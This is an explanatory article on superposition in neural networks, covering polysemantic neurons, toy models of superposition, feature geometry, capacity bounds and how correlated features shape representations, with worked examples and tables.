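# Superposition in neural networks, sparse autoencoders at scale, and the reliability of steering single features

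## What is superposition, and why would a network use it?

Superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a car in an image or of Korean in a text. When features outnumber dimensions, some have to share dimensions, and an attempt to read one feature can pick up a false signal from another. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, proposed superposition to explain why the parts of a network are so hard to understand individually. They later built sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks meant to separate the overlapping features, and steered language models by turning single recovered features up or down. Steering often changes more than intended, and superposition is one possible explanation.

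### Neurons with several meanings

A neural network processes its input in layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called the activation vector, whose length is the layer's number of dimensions. Many layers then apply a simple nonlinear function to each number separately. A common one is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In these layers, each number in the activation vector is called a neuron.

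Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, while others respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined the image classifier InceptionV1 and found neurons for curves at a particular orientation and for dog heads seen from any angle. The same network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite this neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no sign of a shared element, which suggests that the neuron is not detecting some subtle visual property common to cats and cars. Language models also have neurons that respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one, in a small model with 512 neurons, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

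Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features and monosemantic if it responds to one. Polysemantic neurons seem to be common. The blog post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity. This may be partly because the explanations were poor, and researchers disagree about how much neurons mix features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found neurons to be as sparse a set of features as the units of sparse autoencoders. Where neurons do mix features, the network is much harder to interpret, because a single connection between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations.

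The superposition hypothesis is a proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons. Olah and colleagues arrived at it partly by following one feature through InceptionV1. In a middle layer they found a clean car detector, a neuron that responds to windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car signal is instead spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Since cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can still distinguish them, and the network doesn't need a separate neuron for cars. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes more generally that a layer represents features as almost perpendicular directions in the space of its neurons, and that it has more of these directions than neurons. Some neurons must then take part in several features.

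### Features as directions

This explanation rests on an earlier assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, according to which concepts correspond to directions in activation space, and the directions add up. Write n for the number of features and m for the number of dimensions. Each feature i has a direction wᵢ, a list of m numbers, and a value xᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent. The activation vector h is then

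h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

Elhage and colleagues point out that features may be complicated functions of the input. Only the last step, from feature values to activation vector, has to be linear. The formula allows n to exceed m, but an m-dimensional space has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so when n is larger than m, at least two feature directions must overlap.

The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". This arithmetic often fails on other analogies. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe embeddings reached 75% accuracy on one set of analogies and less than 30% on a larger one. The survey separates a strong version of the hypothesis,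 that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circle in which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can count as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a specific model, layer, feature and dataset.

The accuracy of linear probes (simple classifiers that read a property off the activation vector) depends heavily on the choice of feature. In a model trained on games of Othello, probes distinguished black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but they distinguished "my piece" from "your piece" with 99% accuracy. Even a perfect probe shows only that the information can be read from the activations. Testing whether the rest of the network uses it requires an intervention, such as adding the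 feature's direction to the activations and checking whether the output changes.

Much of this work concerns the residual stream of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the running sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Each layer reads from this sum and adds its own output. Because no nonlinearity acts on the stream's coordinates individually, you could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The coordinates therefore have no special role and are not neurons in the sense used here, but the stream can still carry more features than it has dimensions.

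A block of neurons in a transformer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the neurons in the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model outnumber those dimensions by 100 to 1. The residual stream may therefore have too few dimensions for all the information it carries, but the ratio doesn't prove this, because many neurons may write much the same thing.

### Three features in a plane

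How can a layer get away with overlapping directions? Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case small enough to do by hand. Place three directions of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, take the inner product of the activation vector with that feature's direction: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The inner product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −1/2. That −1/2 is the overlap. A ReLU then cuts off negative readings. Some cases:

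| Feature values | Activation vector | Raw readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the reading is exact at any positive strength. When two are equally active, each is read at half its value. If one of the two is much weaker than the other, it is read as zero. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation vector is the same as for an input with no active features, so no method of reading the vector can distinguish those two cases.

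The false signal is called interference. For directions of length 1, the raw reading of feature i is

xᵢ + Σ xⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ), summed over all other features j

The first term is the signal. Each term in the sum is interference from another feature, which is zero if that feature is absent or its direction is perpendicular to wᵢ. The ReLU removes interference that pushes an absent feature's reading below zero, but it cannot undo interference that lowers an active feature's reading.

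Whether this arrangement helps the network depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each of the three features is either 0 or 1 and is active independently on a share p of inputs. If p is 0.5, two or more are active on half of all inputs. If p is 0.01, each feature is absent on 99% of inputs (a sparsity of 0.99), and two or more are active on about three inputs in 10,000.

A more cautious design gives two features an axis each and always guesses the average value for the third, for an expected squared error of p(1 − p). In the shared plane, the squared error is 0.5 when two features are active together and 3 when all three are, so the expected error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The two designs have equal error at p = 1/3, and sharing does better below that. At p = 0.01, its error is about one sixty-fifth of the cautious design's. The remaining error occurs only on the rare inputs where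 features coincide, and when all three do, the network recovers none of them.

Superposition can arise from training, which adjusts the weights to reduce average error. If features are sparse enough, overlapping directions can reduce that error. Many features of language probably are that sparse. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example, since language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, whose names presumably appear far less than once in a million tokens. Higher dimensions also help, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, and their overlaps can be much smaller than 1/2.

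*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) explains the trade-off using codes for coloured shapes, borrowed from Thorpe (1989). Four colours and four shapes make 16 objects. A code with one neuron per colour and one per shape needs eight neurons. Four on-off neurons are enough if each object gets its own pattern, since 2⁴ = 16, but such a code can represent only one object at a time, and a later layer has no simple way to pick out everything red. Features that combine freely use up the available patterns, but if features rarely occur together, most combinations never arise, and the unused patterns can represent other features.

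### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for each of two features with values x₁ and x₂. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees moves them to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron now holds 0.71(x₁ − x₂) and the second 0.71(x₁ + x₂), so both respond to both features. The inner product of the two directions is still zero, so each feature can be read exactly, whatever the value of the other. Rotating the axes back would restore one neuron per feature.

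For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition in terms of feature directions rather than neurons. Under their definition, features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can recover every feature's value to a stated accuracy. The rotated pair is not in superposition because its directions do not overlap.

A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several features, without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example. Imagine a network with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, of which exactly one is present at a time. Each feature calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly on a quarter of inputs and has to guess among three tokens on the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network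 always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss under the standard training objective of language models. But later layers can't tell A from B, so the network has not stored them as separate features. Bricken and colleagues also found in practice that neurons did not become cleanly interpretable when they forced activations to be extremely sparse, which rules out superposition.

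The rotated case is less natural in a layer whose nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately than in the residual stream, because the nonlinearity gives features some reason to line up with the neurons. That incentive may be weak. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports toy experiments in which networks had more neurons than they needed and solved their task perfectly, but still ended up with polysemantic neurons. A reader's comment on the post adds that a direction may seem to have several meanings because it represents a single concept the observer doesn't know. For example, someone who knows little thermodynamics might see a direction that tracks entropy rise when a system warms and again when two gases mix, and conclude that it stands for two unrelated things.

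### Where the idea came from

The earliest account of superposition in artificial neural networks known to Elhage and colleagues is *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016). In it, Arora, Li and colleagues argued that the embedding of a word with several senses, such as "tie" (the garment, the drawn match, the act of fastening), is a weighted sum of the vectors those senses would have had as separate words. In their mathematical model, each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense.

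They tested this by creating ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with a single invented word throughout the text, trained a vector for the invented word, and compared it with the predicted sum. With ten pairs, the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was about 0.9. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still above 0.7. Unrelated vectors of 300 numbers would have a similarity close to zero.

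To recover real senses, Arora and colleagues looked for a shared set of directions that could approximately reproduce each word's vector as a sum of at most five of them. About 2,000 directions worked best, although the space had only 300 dimensions. For "tie", the method returned directions near words for clothing, sports seasons, goalless matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. The last is a mistake, and the method often made mistakes of this kind. There was no true list of senses to compare with, so the better evidence that the directions weren't just an artefact is that runs from different random starting points found largely the same ones.

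The method, sparse coding, was already in use in neuroscience and image processing. It is closely related to compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that studies when a long list of numbers, most of them zero, can be recovered from fewer measurements than it has entries. In compressed sensing the measurement directions are known, but sparse coding has to find them as well, as does anyone studying the inside of a trained network. Bricken and colleagues note that exact recovery is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, so a network that reads its own overlapping features must use a cruder method.

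By 2020, the study of InceptionV1 had extended the idea from word vectors to neurons, but no one knew a trained network's true features or how many it had. Elhage and colleagues got around this in 2022 by training very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen. When those features were sparse enough, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

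## When does a small network put features in superposition, and how does it arrange them?

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of n feature values into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild the list. They could then see from the trained weights which features a network had kept and which directions represented them.

### The toy model

Each input is a list x of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Some features matter more to a task than others, so each feature also has an importance Iᵢ, a fixed weight on errors in that feature. For example, a floppy-ear detector is presumably more useful than most other features to an image classifier that distinguishes dog breeds.

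The network works in two steps:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a grid of numbers with m rows and n columns. Its columns are the feature directions w₁ to wₙ, so h is the same weighted sum of directions as before. The second step uses Wᵀ, the same grid with rows and columns swapped, to take the inner product of h with every feature direction. It then adds a constant bᵢ, the bias, to each result and applies the ReLU. Put together, the model is

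x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is wᵢ · wⱼ, so the diagonal holds the squared lengths of the directions and everything off the diagonal is overlap. With ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere and no bias, the output would equal the input, but this is impossible when n exceeds m. Training looks for the best compromise by reducing the average of

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained a linear model, which is the same network without the final ReLU. In one experiment they used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 70% as important as the one before. The linear model kept the five most important features, gave each its own dimension, and used the bias to output the average value for the other fifteen. Sparsity did not change this solution. The ReLU model found the same solution when every feature was active on every input. As the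 features became sparser, it kept more than five, starting with overlaps among the less important ones, and in the sparsest runs every feature overlapped with others. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave similar results.

With five dense features and only two dimensions, the network gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and drops the rest. At 80% sparsity, it keeps four in two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in exactly opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

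### What the ReLU changes

Why does the linear model never do this? Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier analysis of linear networks, in which the loss is roughly

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)², the second sum running over all pairs with i ≠ j

The first term measures feature benefit. It shrinks to zero as a feature's direction approaches length 1, so representing the feature reduces this part of the loss. The second term measures interference, which is squared, so positive and negative overlaps add equally to the loss. In a linear model, interference always cancels or outweighs the benefit of fitting in an extra feature.

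For the ReLU model, they grouped inputs by how many features are active. If features are sparse enough, most inputs that contain anything contain just one feature. With 20 features that are each active on 1% of inputs, this is true of about nine in ten non-empty inputs. When feature i alone is active, with value 1, the loss is

Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)², summed over all other features j

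The ReLU removes the interference from negative overlaps, so only positive overlaps cause errors. A negative bias can remove those errors too if the overlaps are small.

The bias removes false readings but also distorts true ones. In the pentagon, each direction has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. Without a bias, a feature with value 1 causes a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour. A bias of −0.31 would remove this but would also lower the true reading to 0.69. The network can compensate by lengthening the directions. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, a lone feature of value 1 reads as exactly 1 and the other four read as 0, but a lone feature of value 0.5 reads as 0.28. Trained pentagons had a milder form of this compromise, with a slight negative bias and directions that were not exactly of length 1.

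### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case exactly. Two features are each either 0 or 1, independently, and each is active with probability p. The layer has a single dimension, and W = [1, −1], so h = x₁ − x₂. The decoder reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). With p = 0.05:

| Feature values | Probability | h | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
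| 0, 0 | 0.9025 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.0475 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.0475 | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0, 0 |

The readings are wrong only in the last row, where both features are off by 1. The expected squared error is 2p², or 0.005. If the layer instead stored the first feature perfectly and always output 0 for the second, the error would be p, or 0.05, ten times as much. (Guessing the second feature's average value instead of 0 would bring this down only to 0.0475.)

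R² is the share of a feature's variance that a readout recovers. For the ReLU readout, it is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.95 here and approaches 1 as p shrinks. The best linear readout of either feature has an R² of exactly 0.5 for any p, because half of the variance of h comes from the other feature. Its total error over both features is p(1 − p), the same as storing one feature and guessing the average of the other, so a linear readout gains nothing from the shared dimension. A linear probe can therefore score badly on a feature that the layer stores well.

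### A sharp boundary

Now let errors on the second feature count I times as much as errors on the first. Dropping the second feature costs pI, dropping the first costs p, and sharing costs p²(1 + I). Sharing is cheapest when I lies between p/(1 − p) and (1 − p)/p:

| Share of inputs on which each feature is active | Sharing wins if the second feature's relative importance is |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | between 0.01 and 99 |
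| 0.05 | between 0.053 and 19 |
| 0.2 | between 0.25 and 4 |
| 0.4 | between 0.67 and 1.5 |
| 0.5 or more | never |

Below the range it is best to drop the second feature, and above it the first.

Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes in trained networks, using feature values spread between 0 and 1. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the share of active inputs from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The result resembles a phase diagram, with separate regions where the network ignores the second feature, stores it in superposition or gives it its own dimension. They also calculated the loss of each arrangement directly. The best arrangement switches abruptly where two loss curves cross, which is why they call the switch a phase change. Three features in two dimensions gave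 similar diagrams, but the network could also give the third feature its own dimension by making the other two share one.

The boundaries between the three arrangements are not always sharp. In a comment published with the article by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the bias. McGrath found that the best weights sometimes change smoothly from one arrangement to another, which explains a blurry patch where the three regions meet. McGrath also found a fourth arrangement, in which both weights are about 0.71. The network then outputs the average of the two features for each one, a reasonable guess if both are important and usually present. In some settings the loss has two separate minima, so training can settle in the worse one.

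Because the boundary is sharp, Elhage and colleagues hoped that superposition could be eliminated in practice. If it is a phase, there may be conditions under which a network has none, whereas a quantity that only fades gradually might never reach zero. In the toy models, they could remove superposition by penalising the size of the hidden activations, though this raised the loss.

### Fractions of a dimension

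To study arrangement separately from importance, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They estimated the number of features kept by summing the squared lengths of all the directions, then divided the number of dimensions by that sum. As sparsity rose, this ratio stayed close to 1 at first, then held near 1/2 over a wide range, where the features formed antipodal pairs. An m-dimensional space can hold at most 2m directions without any positive overlap, and antipodal pairs reach that limit, which may be why they persist over such a wide range.

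They then defined a dimensionality for each feature:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σ(ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator roughly counts how many features share its direction. A feature with a perpendicular direction of its own has D = 1. In the triangle of three directions at 120 degrees, D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The values for individual features clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a shape:

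| Dimensionality | Shape | Features | Dimensions they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | tetrahedron | 4 | 3 |
| 2/3 | triangle | 3 | 2 |
| 1/2 | antipodal pair | 2 | 1 |
| 2/5 | pentagon | 5 | 2 |
| 3/8 | square antiprism (two parallel squares, one turned by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 |

There was also a cluster at 0, for features the network had not learned.

Several of these shapes are solutions to the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons confined to a sphere would spread out. The toy model solves a related problem in which only positive overlaps repel. Its 30 dimensions split into small, mutually perpendicular subspaces, each containing one shape. For example, five features in three dimensions could form two pyramids joined at a triangular base, with values of 2/3 for the three corners of the triangle and 1/2 for the two tips. The triangle and the pair of tips lie in perpendicular subspaces,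 so they don't interfere with each other. Dividing the space this way limits how many features can interfere with any given one.

The shapes can also change suddenly. Elhage and colleagues started with a pentagon of five features, each active on 5% of inputs, and varied how often one of them occurred. The other four moved away from it as it became more frequent and toward it as it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the network stopped representing the rare feature. Gradient descent, the standard training method, had trouble moving from one shape to another, so they trained each network several times and kept the best. In larger networks, single features jumped from one fraction of a dimension to another during training, and the loss dropped abruptly when they did.

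Elhage and colleagues expect real networks to show superposition too, along with the mix of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. They are "much more uncertain" about whether their results on geometry and training will carry over. They describe the geometry as seeming "too elegant to be true" and think it is at least partly peculiar to their toy model. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced many of the toy-model results. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the article, later reported that the geometric shapes often become cleaner when more features have to fit in the same space and when training lasts longer.

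### How sparse is sparse enough?

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, asked how a network should divide a limited number of dimensions among its features. Each feature has a capacity D between 0 and 1, and the capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. At the optimum, a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that has a fractional share. A feature gets a whole dimension if its benefit from more capacity is still above that shared level at D = 1, and gets nothing if the benefit is below that level even at D = 0. This explains why so many features end up at exactly 0 or 1.

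They then solved a case exactly. Their network has to compute a sum of squares, y = Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, but it has fewer squaring neurons than there are features. Rescale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and let k be the average of its fourth power. The expected loss is then

(k − 1) Σ(|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ(wᵢ · wⱼ)², the second sum running over all pairs with i ≠ j

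These are again benefit and interference, and k determines their relative weight. Sparse features have a large k, because a feature that is almost always zero must take large values when it is active to have a variance of 1. When k is at most 3, capacity has increasing or constant returns, so the best allocation gives whole dimensions to the most important features and nothing to the rest. Above 3, returns diminish, and it can be better for features to share dimensions.

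If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread evenly around zero, then k = 1.8/p, and sharing becomes worthwhile once p is below 0.6. At p = 0.05, k is 36. In a network with three neurons and six features, five of them equally important, the sixth gets a full dimension only if it is at least 2.3 times as important as each of the others. It gets no dimension if it is less than about 9% as important, and a fraction of a dimension in between.

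The exact threshold is specific to this model and assumes independent features. For the two on-off features above, the threshold was p = 0.5. But Scherlis and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated their model with squaring, ReLU and GELU (a smoothed relative of the ReLU). A feature's share switches abruptly between 0 and 1 when features are fairly dense, and changes gradually through fractional values when they are sparse.

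The toy model of Elhage and colleagues and the squaring network both tend to put features in superposition when the features are sparse, but they arrange them differently. Scherlis and colleagues proved that any arrangement that uses the full capacity must split into perpendicular blocks, with interference only inside a block. The toy model produces many small blocks, which are the pairs, triangles and pentagons, while the squaring network puts all its partly represented features in one large block. Small blocks are easier to interpret because you can choose axes that each mix only a few features, whereas in a large block every axis mixes many.

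### Features that occur together

The features so far have been independent, but real features are not. For example, an image that contains fur is more likely to contain ears. Elhage and colleagues tested dependent features using sets that are always active together, though with unrelated values, and sets in which at most one feature is active at a time.

Features that never occur together ended up pointing in opposite directions. This causes no errors, because an antipodal pair fails only when both features are active. Features that occur together got perpendicular directions if there was room. When two groups of ten such features shared ten dimensions, the features within each group were nearly perpendicular, and almost all the overlap was between groups. When there wasn't enough room, features that occur together were placed side by side, with a positive overlap. When there was even less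 room, the network merged two such features into one direction that represents their sum and lost the difference between them.

In a series of runs with three such pairs in two dimensions, the arrangement depended on sparsity. When each pair was active on less than about 5% of inputs, all six features stayed separate and formed a hexagon. One pair merged between 5% and 15%, two pairs had merged by 20%, and all three were merged from 25% upward. Above 50%, the solution was equivalent to principal component analysis (PCA), the standard linear method that keeps only the directions in which the data vary most.

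In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual picture of interference as noise is incomplete for data with correlations like these. For example, if two features always have the same value and both have the direction 0.71 in a single dimension, their overlap is 0.5 and the reading of the first feature is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. This equals x₁, because x₁ = x₂. Half of the reading is interference, and the reading would be wrong without it. Prieto and colleagues call such interference constructive, and they use the term linear superposition for cases where a linear decoder can recover overlapping features accurately. The limit of 0.5 for linear readouts no longer applies, because it assumed independent features.

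To study this with realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues replaced the synthetic features with words. They cut the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-103 into about 1.8 million chunks and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each. They then trained the same kind of autoencoder as Elhage and colleagues to compress these lists. Words with related meanings formed clusters when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when they added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

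They explain this by the different amounts of weight the two strategies need. If the ReLU has to filter out interference, each feature needs a direction of length about 1, so the squared lengths add up to roughly n. If the data lie close to an m-dimensional subspace, the network can project onto it, and the squared lengths add up to only m. Both weight decay and a narrow layer therefore favour constructive interference. The ReLU can still remove any remaining harmful interference.

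The months of the year formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions. Neighbouring months tend to appear in the same texts. Seasonal words lined up with the months they occur with, so "December" contributes to the reading of "Christmas". If a passage mentions all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" cancel.

A simpler experiment, using 12 features with circular correlations, shows how the arrangement changes with the number of dimensions. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network does. With six to ten, it mostly used antipodal pairs, and with twelve, every feature had its own dimension. The same kind of network can therefore produce polygons or circles under different conditions.

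Researchers have also found clusters and circles of months in language models, which the original toy model does not explain. This supports Prieto and colleagues' account only modestly, because their network just stores which words are present, while a language model has to predict text and may arrange months in a circle for other reasons. Their result does change what an overlap might mean for steering. If overlaps were only noise that training had failed to remove, turning up one feature should disturb an arbitrary set of others. If they follow co-occurrence, turning up "December" should raise "Christmas" in particular, through a link the network normally uses.

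### Small changes with large effects

Adversarial examples are inputs with a small, deliberately chosen change that causes a large error. Elhage and colleagues noticed that superposition makes such changes easy to find. Without superposition, the first row of WᵀW is (1, 0, 0, …), so the first feature's reading depends only on that feature. With it, the row is more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small overlap. An attacker can then change many other features slightly, each in the direction that increases the error, and the effects add up.

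The size of the effect follows from the dimensionality formula. If a feature's direction has length 1, its row has squared length 1/Dᵢ. An input change of length δ moves the raw reading most when it points along the row. It then moves the reading by δ/√Dᵢ and adds δ²/Dᵢ to the squared error. This addition is twice as large for a feature in an antipodal pair as for one with its own dimension, and 2.5 times as large for a feature in a pentagon.

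Measurements by Elhage and colleagues fit this. They allowed attacks up to a tenth of the average length of an input. Searching for attacks with gradients worked poorly because the ReLUs output zero on nearly all inputs, where the gradient is also zero, so they calculated the best attack on each feature directly and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, closely following the number of features per dimension. Training networks to resist such attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks 80% as long as the input. They were reluctant to extend the result to real networks, since there are good explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition.

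### Sharing neurons without a shortage

The hidden layer in these models has no nonlinearity, so its coordinates are not neurons. Elhage and colleagues made them neurons by adding a ReLU there as well, then trained networks with ten features and five neurons. When features were active on at least half of the inputs, every neuron represented one feature. When they were active on 20% to 50% of inputs, three neurons still represented one feature each, while the other two together encoded three. Below about 8%, every neuron was polysemantic. These results come from the best of 1,000 networks trained at each setting, so a typical network may show a less clear pattern.

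A weakness of this version is that the task doesn't require the extra ReLU. If the hidden layer has a bias, training makes the bias large enough to keep the neurons positive, so the ReLU has no effect. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks to compute absolute values, which does require the hidden ReLU, and again found polysemantic neurons once features were sparse.

In all these cases the network had more features than neurons, but *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte and colleagues, 2024) shows that polysemantic neurons can also form when there are enough neurons for every feature. The cause is the random initial weights, which leave each feature slightly correlated with many neurons. If training favours sparse activations, for example through a penalty on their total size, the neuron with the largest initial weight for a feature tends to become the only one that represents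 it. Sometimes the same neuron has the largest initial weight for two unrelated features. If those two weights have opposite signs, the features can settle on that neuron as an antipodal pair, and the loss does not push them apart.

You can estimate how many neurons two features will share in a layer with n features and m neurons. Two features start with the same leading neuron with probability 1/m, and their signs are opposite half of the time. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, so roughly n²/(4m) neurons are shared. For 256 features, that is about 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and about 4 in a layer of 4,096. Trained networks in this size range matched the estimate well.

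So a polysemantic neuron does not prove that a layer ran out of dimensions. Overlapping directions don't prove it either, since the two features on such a neuron point in exactly opposite directions while other dimensions are unused. Widening the layer would also be an inefficient remedy, because doubling the number of neurons only halves the number of neurons shared by accident. However, that estimate comes from training data in which no two features are active together, so sharing a neuron does not raise the loss. If features were sometimes active together, sharing would raise the loss, and training would tend to move them apart.

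## How many features can a layer hold, and how many can it compute with?

The number of features a layer with m dimensions can hold depends on how many are active at once, how the next layer reads them, and whether a reading must be right for every input or only for most. Computing new features takes more resources than storing them.

### The least possible overlap

If n feature directions of length 1 share m dimensions, their squared overlaps cannot add up to less than a certain total:

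Σ(wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ n(n − m)/m, summed over all i ≠ j

Shi and colleagues derive this from WᵀW, the grid of overlaps. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches space along its own perpendicular axes) add up to n. At most m of them are nonzero, because W has only m rows. The squared entries have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal, at n/m each. The minimum is therefore m(n/m)² = n²/m. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves n(n − m)/m.

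The sum has n(n − 1) terms, and the largest term is at least as large as the average. So at least one pair must have an overlap whose absolute value is at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))), which is known as the Welch bound.

For the pentagon, with five features in two dimensions, the total squared overlap must be at least 7.5. Each direction has two overlaps of 0.31 and two of −0.81, whose squares add up to 1.5, so the total for all five directions is exactly 7.5. The pentagon's worst overlap is 0.81, above the Welch bound of 0.61, because its overlaps are not all the same size.

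In a wide layer, each overlap between features can be tiny while their total is large. With 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the Welch bound is only 0.03, but the squared overlaps of an average feature with all the others add up to at least 99. If the next layer reads every feature with a plain inner product, one active feature of value 1 causes a total squared error of about 99, whereas dropping that feature would cause an error of 1. Steering, which adds a feature's direction from outside, shifts the same readings. If the overlaps are all close to 0.03, a small negative bias and a ReLU remove the whole error.

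Better reading directions can reduce a linear readout's error only to a certain limit. Shi and colleagues show that, for independent features of equal variance, the best linear readout has the same total error as giving each dimension to one feature and dropping the remaining features.

### Who reads the features

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish between representing features linearly, as a sum of directions, and reading them linearly, with an inner product. They require one fixed set of reading directions to recover every feature to within an error ε, for every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1. The required width grows almost as k².

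A width m of order k² log n/ε² is enough. If no overlap exceeds ε/k, then k active features cannot shift any reading by more than ε. Random directions have overlaps this small once m is of order log n/(ε/k)², which equals k² log n/ε².

Garg and colleagues prove that no choice of directions can do much better. A matrix with ones on the diagonal and small numbers everywhere else must have a high rank, but the rank here is at most m. If m is too small, every sizeable group of features therefore contains a pair in which the reading of one picks up the other by more than ε/k. By counting such pairs, they show that some reading picks up at least 2k other features by that much. At least k of these errors have the same sign, so an input with exactly k of those features active pushes the reading off by more than ε. To avoid this, m must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(n/k).

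A feature can be read along a direction different from its own. For example, two features with directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) overlap heavily, but reading the first along (1, −1) and the second along (0, 1.41) recovers both features' values exactly. Interference arises only when one feature's reading direction overlaps with another feature's own direction. Garg and colleagues show that features with nearly parallel directions can still be readable, but not if all the vectors must have a length close to 1.

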